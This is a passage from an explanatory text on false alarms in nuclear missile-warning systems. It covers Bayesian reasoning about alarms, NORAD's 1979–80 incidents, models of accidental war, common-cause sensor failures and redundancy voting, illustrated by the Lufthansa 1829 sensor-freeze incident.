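More data would tighten the limit. Marsh gives NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, when the number of possible-threat conferences rose every year, from 43 to 255. They totalled 999, so the rule of three would put the limit at 0.3 per cent. But over those years NORAD began using more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union tested more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff changed the criteria for calling a conference. Marsh uses these changes to explain why the count rose without any rise in danger. They also mean that the 999 conferences were not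 all called under the same conditions.

All this evidence comes from years without a superpower war, so it may not apply in a crisis. It is also subject to selection bias, because a full-scale nuclear attack would probably have ended the record-keeping. Anyone still able to read such a record is therefore likely to find no attack in it.

### What if the prior is itself uncertain?

The worked example started from odds of one in a million, but nobody knows the real figure. In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, the risk analysts Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck define probability as a degree of belief and separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first is about whether an attack is happening and whether the sensors will detect it. The second is about the probabilities themselves, which may rest on very little evidence.

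A calculation can deal with these in two stages. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that relations are normal, in which case the chance of attack is one in a million per hour, and a 10 per cent chance that the adversary is secretly preparing for war, in which case it is one in a thousand per hour. The sensor from the example then sounds.

The analyst first raises the probability that the adversary is secretly preparing for war from 10 to 18 per cent. An alarm is about twice as likely during such preparations, because real attacks then cause about as many alarms as errors do. Given an alarm, the chance of attack is 0.1 per cent if relations are normal and about 50 per cent if the adversary is preparing for war. Weighting these figures by the revised probabilities gives an overall chance of about 9 per cent.

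That is about ninety times higher than the answer from the most likely prior alone. Nearly all of it comes from the small chance that the analyst is badly wrong about the adversary. The analyst is also less certain than before the alarm, when an attack seemed almost impossible. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) makes the same general point, that examining signals can increase uncertainty as well as reduce it.

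Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck also ask how much this second kind of uncertainty should matter to a prudent decision-maker. Someone who must act at once and cares only about the average outcome needs only the 9 per cent figure. If there is time to find out more, it helps to know that this figure is a weighted average of 0.1 and 50 per cent, because a reliable report on the adversary's preparations would sharply raise or lower the estimate.

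### Models of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to estimate the risk of war from the rate of false alarms. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the steps from an alarm to a launch. They found that a country would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real one unless it adopted launch on warning, firing before any missile landed. They thought both superpowers believed they would have to do this in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's figures, they concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50 per cent of the time during a lengthy crisis.

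A later model that borrows from theirs helps explain how the risk could be so high. If false alarms take *y* minutes to resolve on average, and leaders have *w* minutes before they must decide, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*). This assumes that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. With an average of 3.5 minutes, about 0.3 per cent of alarms would outlast the 20-minute deadline typical for a missile from the Soviet Union. About 40 per cent would outlast the three and a quarter minutes that a submarine-launched missile might allow. At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would bring about 21 possible-threat alarms. If each had a one-in-thirty chance of being unresolved at the deadline, the chance of at least one such alarm would be about 50 per cent.

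The figure assumes a crisis and launch on warning, and it refers to a dangerous alarm rather than a war. Marsh had criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every possible-threat conference as a false alarm. NORAD used that term only for a false display of missiles heading for defended territory. Marsh counted only six of these from 1977 to 1983, compared with 999 conferences. She also objected to the assumption that retaliation would follow automatically if an alarm took too long to resolve.

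In Marsh's model, how often a President would face a false alarm depends on the launch policy. If the policy required a warning from only one sensor family, it might happen about once a year. If it required both infrared and radar, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time she allows for carrying out a launch order. She assumes that false alarms occur randomly and independently, at a combined rate of one a year, and calculates that such an overlap would take more than 19,467 years on average. That wait is so long almost entirely because she assumes independence, but one fault or one set of test data could cause false alarms in both systems at once.

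*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) included the probability of a crisis, which Wallace and colleagues had left out. Its fault tree breaks an accidental war into the events that would have to combine to cause it. On one branch, a serious false alarm occurs, officers escalate it to a missile attack conference and leaders decide to launch. The model multiplies the yearly rate of such alarms by the probabilities of the later steps and adds the results across branches. Barrett and colleagues took false-alarm rates from the NORAD figures, assumed that Russia's were similar, and used one US–Russian crisis in 50 years as the most likely rate.

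Because many of these values are uncertain, they ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from ranges. The annual probability of an accidental war had a mean of 2 per cent, a median of 0.9 per cent and a 90 per cent interval from 0.02 to 7 per cent. Their assumptions put the two countries in crisis less than 0.2 per cent of the time on average, but crises contributed about half the risk. The median fell by about two thirds if both countries moved their missile submarines farther from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to decide.

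The least certain step is the decision to launch. For the probability *p* of an event that has not happened in *n* opportunities, Barrett and colleagues use the density (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*, which has an average of 1/(*n* + 2). They found one relevant case in calm conditions, in 1995, when Russian leaders considered how to respond to a Norwegian research rocket and did not launch. This gives an average launch probability of one in three. They found no relevant case in a crisis, so their *Appendix and Supplement* treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two. With a launch probability of one in a hundred, the same model gives a mean annual risk below 0.1 per cent.

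Under this method, if serious false alarms are rarer, there are fewer past cases of officers declining to promote one, so the model assigns a higher probability to promotion. This partly cancels the benefit of having fewer false alarms.

Barrett and colleagues ask readers to give more weight to the ranges and general trends than to particular values. They acknowledge that their alarm data were about thirty years old, because NORAD had released no counts since the mid-1980s. They check their results against the 37 years without an accidental war, which give a 95 per cent upper limit of 8 per cent on the annual risk. Their mean is below that limit, but so is a risk of one in a billion. They also compare their median with an estimate by the engineer Martin Hellman, who put the risk of nuclear deterrence failing from all causes at about 1 per cent a year. The agreement is only weak support, since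 they took their crisis rate from him. Hellman says in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that an in-depth assessment of deterrence would still need significant research.

### Are the priors only guesses?

Published priors for an unprecedented attack depend on contestable choices, so a sceptic could object that they are just guesses that Bayes' rule makes look scientific. In *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, Standley, Nuño and Sharpe start from wars between states since 1816. They multiply a 31 per cent chance of one such war in a year by the share of states that were defending, 62 per cent, and the share of wars involving countries now in NATO, 46 per cent. This gives an 8.8 per cent annual chance of an attack on NATO, or about one in 100,000 per hour. That is ten times the prior in the worked example, and would make a single alarm about 1 per cent likely to be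 real. But most of those wars began before anyone had nuclear missiles, and the researchers would have found no cases if they had counted only nuclear missile attacks.

*What Are the Odds* (2018) estimates that the chance of nuclear war over 66 years was more than half. The estimate combines limited evidence for three routes to nuclear war with assumed priors that look reasonable. The paper defends the exercise as a way to sort through conflicting claims when certainty is impossible.

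The objection weakens the one-sensor example less than it seems to, because we can calculate how high the prior must be before an alarm is more likely to be real than false. With a likelihood ratio of 990, the prior odds of an attack must be better than 1 in 990. At one decision an hour, that means expecting an attack about every 41 days. Hardly anyone believes this in normal times, so people who disagree enormously about the prior can still agree that a lone alarm is probably false. Refusing to state a prior doesn't avoid the issue, since an officer who doubts an alarm because the Soviet leader is in New York is already using one.

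The same objection applies to the likelihood ratio, though sceptics raise it less often there. Nobody has measured how well a warning system detects a massive nuclear attack. Engineers have to infer the hit rate from test launches and simulations, so the 99 per cent in the example would also be partly a guess.

### The same alarm in a crisis

In a crisis, the prior probability of an attack may approach the level at which an alarm is more likely to be real than false. If it rises to one in a thousand per hour, an alarm that would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being real in normal times has about a 50 per cent chance. The sensor has not improved, and it may perform worse because both sides are moving forces and testing equipment. If false alarms became ten times as common, the chance would fall to about 9 per cent. The result depends heavily on guesses about these rates, and people have little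 time to improve them during a crisis.

RAND, an American research organisation, notes that leaders may be more willing to launch on apparent signs of an attack during a crisis, so a false alarm is more dangerous than in peacetime. A missed attack is also more likely. The higher prior probability of an attack is a reason to respond to weaker evidence, but the greater danger of a mistaken launch is a reason to demand stronger evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, by Blum and Paté-Cornell, describes an analyst with a similar problem, who must either warn a decision-maker now or wait for more signals while the situation changes.

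According to Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared sensors, radar and strategic intelligence about the adversary's intentions, and positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Intelligence about a crisis is a good reason to raise the prior probability of an attack, but under this formula it could replace a sensor. A tense week and one false alarm could have convinced NORAD that an attack was under way. In a crisis, NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it.

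## When does agreement between sensors count as evidence?

NORAD's two-out-of-three formula assumes that a second report adds evidence to the first. How much it adds depends on how often the two sources are wrong at the same time, and even a small amount of shared error can remove most of the benefit.

### Two alarms, then three

In the earlier example, an alarm from a sensor with a 99 per cent detection rate and a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate multiplied prior odds of one in a million by 990. Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates sounds in the same hour.

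An analyst can multiply the two likelihood ratios if the sensors are conditionally independent, which means that, given the true state of the world, an error by one sensor doesn't change the probability of an error by the other. Their reports can still be related, because both sensors respond to missiles and so tend to raise alarms together during attacks. But in an hour without an attack, the second sensor's chance of a false alarm must remain 0.1 per cent even if the first gives one.

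The probability that both sensors sound is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 during an attack and 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, in a quiet hour. The likelihood ratio for the pair is therefore 980,100. The posterior odds are 980,100 to a million, or 0.98, which is a probability of 0.98 ÷ 1.98, about 50 per cent. A third alarm multiplies the odds by another 990, to about 970 to 1, or a probability of 99.9 per cent.

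The second sensor's alarm is evidence of an attack only because the sensor could have stayed silent, and its silence would be evidence against one. It is silent in 1 per cent of attacks and 99.9 per cent of quiet hours, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.01. If the first sensor sounds an alarm and the second stays silent, the chance of an attack is about one in 100,000.

### When one cause trips every sensor

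Now suppose that 1 per cent of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that trips all the sensors at once, such as a power fault, a batch of test data or a deception aimed at several sensors. Each sensor still gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of quiet hours, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would see no difference. The common cause occurs in one hour in 100,000, or about once in 11 years. Each sensor's other false alarms occur independently, in 0.099 per cent of quiet hours.

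Two sensors can now both be wrong because of the common cause or by coincidence:

- common cause: 0.00001
- coincidence: 0.00099 × 0.00099 ≈ 0.000001
- total: about 0.000011

The likelihood ratio for two alarms is 0.9801 divided by this total, or about 89,000. The posterior odds are 0.089, so the probability of a real attack is about 8 per cent instead of 50.

With a third sensor, the chance of a triple coincidence falls to about one in a billion, but the common cause is as frequent as before. The total probability of a joint false alarm is still about 0.00001, so the likelihood ratio is about 97,000 and the probability of an attack rises only to about 9 per cent. The table shows the results when common causes account for other shares of false alarms.

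| Sensors that all sound | No common cause | 0.1% of false alarms | 1% of false alarms | 10% of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Two | 50% | 33% | 8% | 1% |
| Three | 99.9% | 49% | 9% | 1% |
| Four | 99.9999% | 49% | 9% | 1% |

There is a ceiling in each of the last three columns. Let *c* be the probability of the common cause in a quiet hour. The chance that every sensor sounds is at most 1 during an attack and at least *c* when there is none, so:

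posterior odds ≤ prior odds ÷ *c*

Agreement alone makes an attack more likely than not only if the common cause is rarer than attacks. In the example, the common cause would have to occur less than once in 114 years, and no test programme could run long enough to show that. Voting among sensors has the same limit.

When one sensor alarms and another stays silent, a cause that trips every sensor cannot be responsible, so the silent sensor still reduces the odds of a real attack about a hundredfold.

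Nobody has measured *c* for a missile-warning system, but NORAD's spokesmen gave a hint of its size when they told Hart and Goldwater that random failures in computers and communications might produce a false piece of information two or three times a year. Nobody had kept records before June 1980. If every such failure had imitated agreement among all the sensors, a unanimous warning would have had only a 0.3 to 0.4 per cent chance of being real, given the same prior. This is a worst case, because most failures would not make all the sensors appear to agree. Still, NORAD's estimate suggests that one shared failure in 11 years is not a pessimistic assumption.

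### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have studied the same problem with human witnesses. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that when relatively unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it highly probable even though no single report does. Lewis was mainly interested in memory, since individual memories are also fallible and people trust them partly because they fit together.

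Suppose a crime has 100 equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 20 per cent of the time and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names a suspect, the chance that the suspect is guilty is 20 per cent. If two witnesses independently name the same suspect, the chance is 86 per cent. The probability that both name a given suspect is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if that suspect is guilty, but only (0.8 ÷ 99)², or about 0.000065, if the suspect is innocent. Their agreement is therefore about 610 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, which turns prior odds of guilt of 1 to 99 into about 6 to 1.

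Agreement counts as evidence only if the witnesses are independent and have some initial credibility. If the second witness just repeats the first, the chance of guilt stays at 20 per cent. If the witnesses pick names blindly, each report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a thousand agreeing witnesses would leave the chance at 1 per cent. Lewis required both conditions. Laurence BonJour, in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), held that independence was enough, because sufficient agreement could make the witnesses credible even if none of them deserved any trust at the start. Erik Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005) sides with Lewis on this point.

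A witness of unknown reliability can still have some initial credibility. BonJour's view is tempting because people rarely know how reliable a witness is. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) analyses witnesses who may be reliable or may be answering at random. When such witnesses agree independently, both their story and their reliability become more probable. But each witness is already slightly more likely to name a guilty person than an innocent one, because the witness might be reliable and is otherwise only guessing. The example therefore does not show that agreement can be evidence without initial credibility.

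Olsson, and Bovens and Hartmann, proved that no measure of how well reports fit together can guarantee that the better-fitting set is more probable, even when the sources are independent and equally reliable. The launch points, flight paths and arrival times in a simulated missile raid may match perfectly because one person wrote them to match, so a good fit can prove little.

Agreement on details is stronger evidence than agreement on the alarm alone, if the sensors produce those details independently. Two sensors that can report only "attack" or "no attack" can easily agree by chance. If they also report the same number of missiles, from the same place at the same time, coincidence is much less likely. But a common cause can produce matching details as easily as matching alarms.

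### Infrared and radar

Dual phenomenology pairs infrared satellites with radar to try to make their errors independent, since the two sensors rely on different physics. Sunlight reflected from a cloud might cause a false alarm in the satellite, but it would not give a radar a track to follow. The moon caused a false alarm in the radar at Thule, but it has no burning motor for an infrared satellite to detect.

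The radars detect missiles later than the satellites do. Hart and Goldwater expected the Pave Paws radar to pick up missiles from submarines within minutes of launch, and the BMEWS radars to pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. So at first, the lack of a radar detection is almost no evidence about whether the satellite is right. Waiting until the radars should have detected any missiles uses up part of the time for a decision.

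Two sensors that rely on different physics can both correctly report a real missile that is not part of an attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, attributes the odd reading from the Soviet training launches of March 1980 to one missile whose direction and trajectory seemed to put the United States among the places where it might land. Confirmation from another sensor would have shown that the missile existed, but not why it was launched. Blair's third source, intelligence about the adversary's intentions, bears more directly on that question. But a crisis can produce both worrying intelligence and more false alarms without any attack, so errors in the intelligence and in the sensor warnings are not fully independent either.

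Readings from different sensors can also lose their independence after they are taken. If infrared and radar data pass through one computer, a fault there can falsify both. In 1980, the satellites and Pave Paws sent data directly to all four American command posts. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and sent the results to the other three posts. For submarine-launched missiles, an officer at Strategic Air Command therefore had one display computed from the direct data and another from NORAD. Agreement between the displays did not independently confirm a satellite reading, because both could be based on that same reading. For the BMEWS radars, the officer had only NORAD's analysis.

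### The simulated raid of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's display showed a mass attack by more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The press reported that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* repeats a version of that story. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the regular warning display. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote in March 1980 that tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

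The same attack appeared at Strategic Air Command and at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Three command posts in three states now had matching displays, but these were copies of one report, so in Lewis's terms two of the witnesses were repeating the first.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, describes how officers discovered the mistake. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, wrote that direct lines from the sensors had allowed officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon to notice, in less than a minute, signs that did not fit a mass attack. The satellites and their communication links were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars were working normally but showed no missiles from submarines. It was important to check that the equipment was working, because a broken sensor would show no missiles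 even if some were coming.

Brown wrote that the officers correctly judged the threat spurious less than six minutes after the first alert. According to *November 9, 1979*, a short Air Force history, the test data flowed for three minutes, and eight minutes passed before NORAD expressed confidence that there was no attack. The two accounts may refer to different decisions. Ten fighters and the President's emergency command aircraft had taken off by then, though the President was not aboard.

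A story in the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House official, suggests how much depended on the sensors. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles and then another reporting 2,200. A minute before he planned to call the President, he learned in a third call that other warning systems were not reporting any launches. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and the link between the calls and this alarm comes from the National Security Archive.

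The sensors' data helped expose the mistake because it could reach the command posts without passing through the faulty part of NORAD's system. The difference between infrared and radar contributed little, because neither kind of sensor had made an error and a direct line from either would have cast serious doubt on the display.

Brown concluded that the redundant warning paths had led to the right decisions and removed the risk of hasty action. He was responsible for the system he was defending, but his evidence about the sensors is specific. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the Archive summarises, was less reassured. He pointed out that a false alert could have been more dangerous if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests, because the satellites would have detected real launches that appeared to support the false display. Officers would have had only minutes to notice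 that the numbers and locations did not match.

### Different numbers on different screens

The false warnings of June 1980 also began at NORAD, but at a later stage, when a faulty circuit replaced zeros with 2s in the messages NORAD used to test its lines. These messages had the same format as real attack warnings, so a single wrong digit could turn a line test into a report of 2 or 200 missiles.

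*3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), describes a small version of the same problem on May 28. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's alternate command post in Maryland displayed different numbers of missiles at different times, while NORAD and the Pentagon displayed none. On June 3 and June 6 the posts again disagreed, and large numbers such as 200 and 2,000 appeared suddenly. The direct line from Pave Paws carried no report of missiles.

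The disagreement between posts was strong evidence of a fault, because posts that receive the same account of an attack should show roughly the same thing. In June the circuit altered the messages at random, so different posts received different errors. In November the false data had entered before NORAD's output was split between the posts, so all the screens matched.

People can also add false corroboration. Budura notes that on June 3 the Atlantic Command incorrectly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles while the senior officers were conferring. Anyone who had counted this report as a separate source would have thought the warning had support from outside NORAD.

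Officers who learn to treat disagreement as a sign of a fault may also dismiss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the staff could have dealt with an attack that arrived just after a burst of erroneous data, but they did not have an answer. Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that NORAD's computers and those of the other posts did not process data identically, so they could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known this since 1980, and about half of the differences remained. The posts could therefore disagree during a real attack even if nothing was faulty. Removing the differences would make disagreement a clearer sign of error, but posts running the same program would also share its mistakes.

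### What changed after the false alarms

NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines and switched to ordinary communications test messages, so a corrupted test message would no longer look like a report of missiles. According to GAO, NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning. To keep test data out of the live system, NORAD moved software testing to a separate $16 million centre in Colorado Springs. NORAD officials had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm, but according to the National Security Archive the request failed for lack of funds.

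Strategic Air Command also changed its rule for readying bomber crews. It would now wait until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning system, or until data arrived directly from the sensors. Because either condition was enough, this step did not require dual phenomenology, but crews should no longer go to their aircraft in response to an unsupported number on NORAD's line.

These changes did not depend on having found the right circuit, because the new format made it much harder for a similar error to look like an attack. The National Security Archive quotes a report in which Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. This seems to conflict with the Senate account, in which engineers reproduced the error on June 6, but Brown may have been referring to later attempts.

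GAO thought NORAD could have prevented the November and June failures. It was less hopeful about preventing false reports caused by real objects and launches, because nobody can build a system that covers every exception. Bowsher told Congress in 1985 that NORAD had dealt with the faults of 1979 and 1980 but that "false events have not stopped". Removing one common cause lowers *c* but does not show how many others remain.

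### A demonstration in the Soviet Far East

A similar mistake had already happened in the Soviet Union. On January 13, 1978, a senior party official visited an early-warning radar site in the Far East (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). To show him how the system worked, the unit's commander ran the operational computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's in Moscow. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles were supposed to land. In March 1979, the system treated an American missile trajectory used for calibration as real.

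Here too, the number of command centres that received the alarm was no evidence of an attack, because they all received it from one site. Podvig warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary and rests mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. There may have been other cases of this kind.

Neither alarm activated the procedure for a retaliatory launch. According to Podvig, Soviet planners did not intend to launch on a warning alone. After an alarm, the leadership could issue a preliminary command that allowed a launch order to pass through the system. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

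Waiting to detect explosions was a demanding form of corroboration. Training data in a radar's computer could not cause an explosion, and neither could the kind of satellite error behind the better-known alarm of 1983. A separate fault in the detectors might still have falsely indicated one. But the Soviet Union would have had to absorb the first explosions before replying, so the policy made sense only if enough missiles and communication lines would survive, as Soviet planners believed they would. The Americans looked for independent evidence while the missiles were still in flight, which left them much less time to find it.

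### One verdict or two?

In the cases so far, people compared separate reports. A computer can instead combine data from several sensors into one estimate or verdict. Engineers call this data fusion, and there is a good argument for it.

If two sensors have independent errors, follow the bell curves in the earlier table and are both set at the middle threshold, a system that sounds the alarm only when both pass their thresholds will give a false alarm in one quiet hour in a million. It will also miss about 2 per cent of attacks, because a weak reading from either sensor can block the alarm. A fusion program can instead add the two readings and compare the total with a single threshold. With that threshold set to give the same rate of false alarms, the program will miss only about 0.2 per cent of attacks, because a strong reading from one sensor can make up for a weak one from the other.

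The same flexibility lets one sensor set off the alarm alone. Suppose quiet readings average 0 and readings during an attack average 5.4, in units of the curves' standard deviation. The program sounds the alarm when the total exceeds about 6.7, so a reading of 7 from one sensor is enough even if the other reads 0, the average for quiet conditions. Ordinary noise would almost never produce a reading of 7, but a broken circuit might. The stricter system would not have sounded the alarm. An officer who receives only the word "attack" cannot tell whether both sensors detected something or one of them failed.

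A fusion program can also count the same evidence twice. At Strategic Air Command, data from one satellite could arrive directly and again as part of NORAD's analysis. A program that treated these as independent reports would square the satellite's likelihood ratio, so a false alarm from that satellite would appear to be confirmed by a second source.

Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, apply this concern to China. Writing for Jamestown, an American research organisation, they cite a US Defense Department assessment that China has both infrared satellites and large warning radars. China therefore has the equipment for dual phenomenology. They argue that its interest in fusion could undermine the practice, because a combined verdict can make it harder to trace a detection back to separate kinds of sensor. Under pressure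 to launch before missiles land, operators might rely on a high-confidence combined verdict instead of waiting for two systems to agree.

They also acknowledge that fusion can reduce the effect of noise or an error in any one sensor, keep the system working if a sensor fails, and speed up detection. Some Chinese analysts expect artificial intelligence to help distinguish real alarms from false ones and so leave more time for a decision.

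The evidence about China consists mainly of published writing. In one paper, researchers whom Richter and Tom connect with a missile test complex at Korla propose a faster and more automated way to recognise ballistic missiles by fusing data from several sensors. Other papers by military-affiliated researchers use machine learning to produce a combined output. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on artificial intelligence found that the main worry expressed in them was missed detections. These sources show what some Chinese researchers are interested in. It is an inference that the operational warning system works this way, or that commanders would act on its output without separate confirmation.

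Richter and Tom say in their summary that China "likely lacks" dual phenomenology safeguards, but say in their conclusion that this is difficult to assess with high confidence. The more cautious statement fits the evidence better. Engineers publish papers on detection methods, but a government would probably keep its rules for authorising nuclear use secret, so the absence of such rules from journals is weak evidence that they do not exist. One sign of caution is that in 2021 a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated nuclear retaliation.

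Richter and Tom would change their view if evidence showed that China uses the combined verdict only as advice, or runs a separate assessment for each type of sensor. More discussion of false alarms among China's leaders would also make political safeguards more likely.

A system could combine infrared and radar data to track missiles accurately and still show an officer what each type of sensor found. For one finding to confirm the other, the two would need to come through separate computers and communication lines. Even if NORAD's display in November 1979 had shown infrared and radar findings separately, the simulated raid could have produced both.

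## How many false inputs can redundancy outvote?

A system with several sensors needs a rule for handling conflicting reports. Engineers often add redundancy, meaning more sensors than the system needs, so that the good ones can outvote the bad. How many bad sensors the system can tolerate depends on what the sensors measure and on whether one computer or several must make the decision.

### Five readings of one distance

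Suppose five radars measure the distance to an object about 402 kilometres away. A majority voter looks for at least three readings that agree within a tolerance, here 5 kilometres, because real measurements are rarely identical. A median voter sorts the readings and takes the middle one.

| False readings | All five readings (km) | Median | Three or more that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400, 401, 402, 403, 404 | 402 | 400 to 404 |
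| Two, in agreement | 250, 251, 402, 403, 404 | 402 | 402 to 404 |
| Three, in agreement | 250, 251, 252, 403, 404 | 252 | 250 to 252 |
| Three, scattered | 50, 250, 403, 404, 900 | 403 | None |

Two false readings, whatever their values, cannot move the median outside the range of the true ones, because at least one of the three lowest readings and at least one of the three highest must be true. They can move the average outside that range. In the second row, the average would be 342 kilometres, which is far from every reading.

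Three false readings that agree determine the output under both rules. The majority voter also marks 403 and 404 as outliers, and a system that disconnects outliers would lose its only two working radars. Scattered false readings may do less harm, because the majority voter finds no group of three and can signal a fault. The median is right in the last row only because the false readings fall on both sides of the true ones. If the false readings were 50, 150 and 250, the median would be 250.

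To outvote *f* false readings, a system therefore needs at least 2*f* + 1 sensors. A better voting rule would not lower this minimum, because the same readings in the third row could come from an object near 251 kilometres and two faulty radars, or from an object near 403 kilometres and three faulty ones. The voter chooses 251 because its designer assumed that no more than two radars would fail together, but a common cause can make three or more fail at once.

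In *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (2019), Ren, Mo and colleagues prove a related result for identical sensors that repeatedly measure a fixed quantity. If *q* of them may be false, the best method is to average each sensor's readings over time, discard the *q* highest and *q* lowest averages, and take the mean of the rest. With five sensors and *q* = 2, only the median is left. No method makes the worst-case chance of a large error shrink faster as readings accumulate. The proof assumes that the same sensors stay false throughout. If an attacker can move from one sensor to another, the error can be arbitrarily large.

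### Two frozen sensors on an Airbus

On November 5, 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, was climbing out of Bilbao when its nose dropped and the co-pilot could not bring it back up. The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle is too large, so the flight computers automatically lower the nose to prevent a stall.

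BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), by Germany's air accident investigators, describes how two of the sensors froze about eight minutes after take-off. Both then gave a steady, believable angle of about 4.5 degrees, which did no harm at first. But the angle that triggers the protection gets smaller as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and by 08:03:52 it had fallen to 4.2 degrees. At that moment the co-pilot, who had noticed something odd in the speed display, disengaged the autopilot, and the protection activated.

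The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took the controls, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off about 4,000 feet below where the descent had begun, but he had to keep pulling to stay level.

The flight computers compared each sensor's angle with the mean of all three and rejected any that differed by more than a set amount. When two sensors freeze at the same value, the mean is twice as far from the third sensor as from either of them. If the working sensor had shown 1.5 degrees while the other two were frozen at 4.5, the mean would have been 3.5, which is 2 degrees from the working sensor and 1 degree from the frozen ones. The working sensor would therefore exceed the limit first. The computers rejected the third sensor at 08:04:54, and an onboard fault message listed it. BFU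 does not explicitly say that this sensor was correct, but its account of the other two implies it.

The rejection came a minute after the protection had acted, so it did not cause the descent. The third sensor already had no influence on the calculated angle of attack, because the computers used only the first two sensors for that calculation while they accepted both. They used the third only as a check, which could do nothing except get a sensor rejected.

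The crew first switched off the data unit for the third sensor, which changed nothing. Technicians on the ground then looked at the three angles and suggested that the first two sensors might have frozen. When the crew switched off the second unit, the flight computers had only one acceptable source left and changed to a mode without the protection. The pilots could then fly normally and landed safely. Airbus's emergency procedure for later crews was to deliberately give up the redundancy by turning off two of the three units.

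The two sensors probably froze for the same reason. It had rained during take-off, and the US Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* attributes the jam to water freezing under the moving vanes. The European aviation regulator, EASA (2012), had already warned that two or three sensors blocked at the same angle could set off the protection.

The same fault can also cause a miss. In 2008, an A320 crashed near Perpignan, killing everyone on board, after the crew slowed it down to test its low-speed protections. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water from a rinse three days earlier had frozen inside two angle-of-attack sensors and stopped them from moving. Both sensors still showed a safe angle when the real angle had become dangerous.

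After the Lufthansa incident, regulators required airlines to replace the sensor types most affected by bad weather. The American order, in the Federal Register (2017), covered an estimated 959 aircraft. Better sensors are less likely to freeze together, but a vote among three still cannot correct the error when they do.

### Intervals instead of single values

A sensor can also report an interval instead of a single value. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (1990), Keith Marzullo treats a sensor as correct if its interval contains the true value. If at most *f* of *n* sensors are false, the true value must lie in at least *n* − *f* of the intervals. His method finds every point that lies in at least that many intervals and reports the smallest interval that covers all these points.

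Suppose three correct radars place an object at 398 to 402, 399 to 403 and 400 to 404 kilometres, and two false ones place it near 250. Only the points from 400 to 402 lie in three intervals, so the combined result is narrower than any single report. The false radars can do more damage if they report wide intervals. If both report 0 to 1,000 kilometres, every point in at least one correct interval now lies in at least three intervals, and the result widens to 398 to 404. It still contains the true distance, but it is 6 kilometres wide, compared with 4 for each correct interval.

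False sensors cannot widen the result in this way if they make up less than a third of the total. Each end of the combined interval lies in at least *n* − *f* reports, so at least *n* − 2*f* reports contain both ends. If *n* − 2*f* is greater than *f*, at least one of those reports is correct, and the result is no wider than that report. If at least a third but fewer than half of the sensors are false, some report still contains both ends, though it may be a false one. If half or more are false, their reports can create a second cluster far away, and the width has no limit.

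### When several computers must agree

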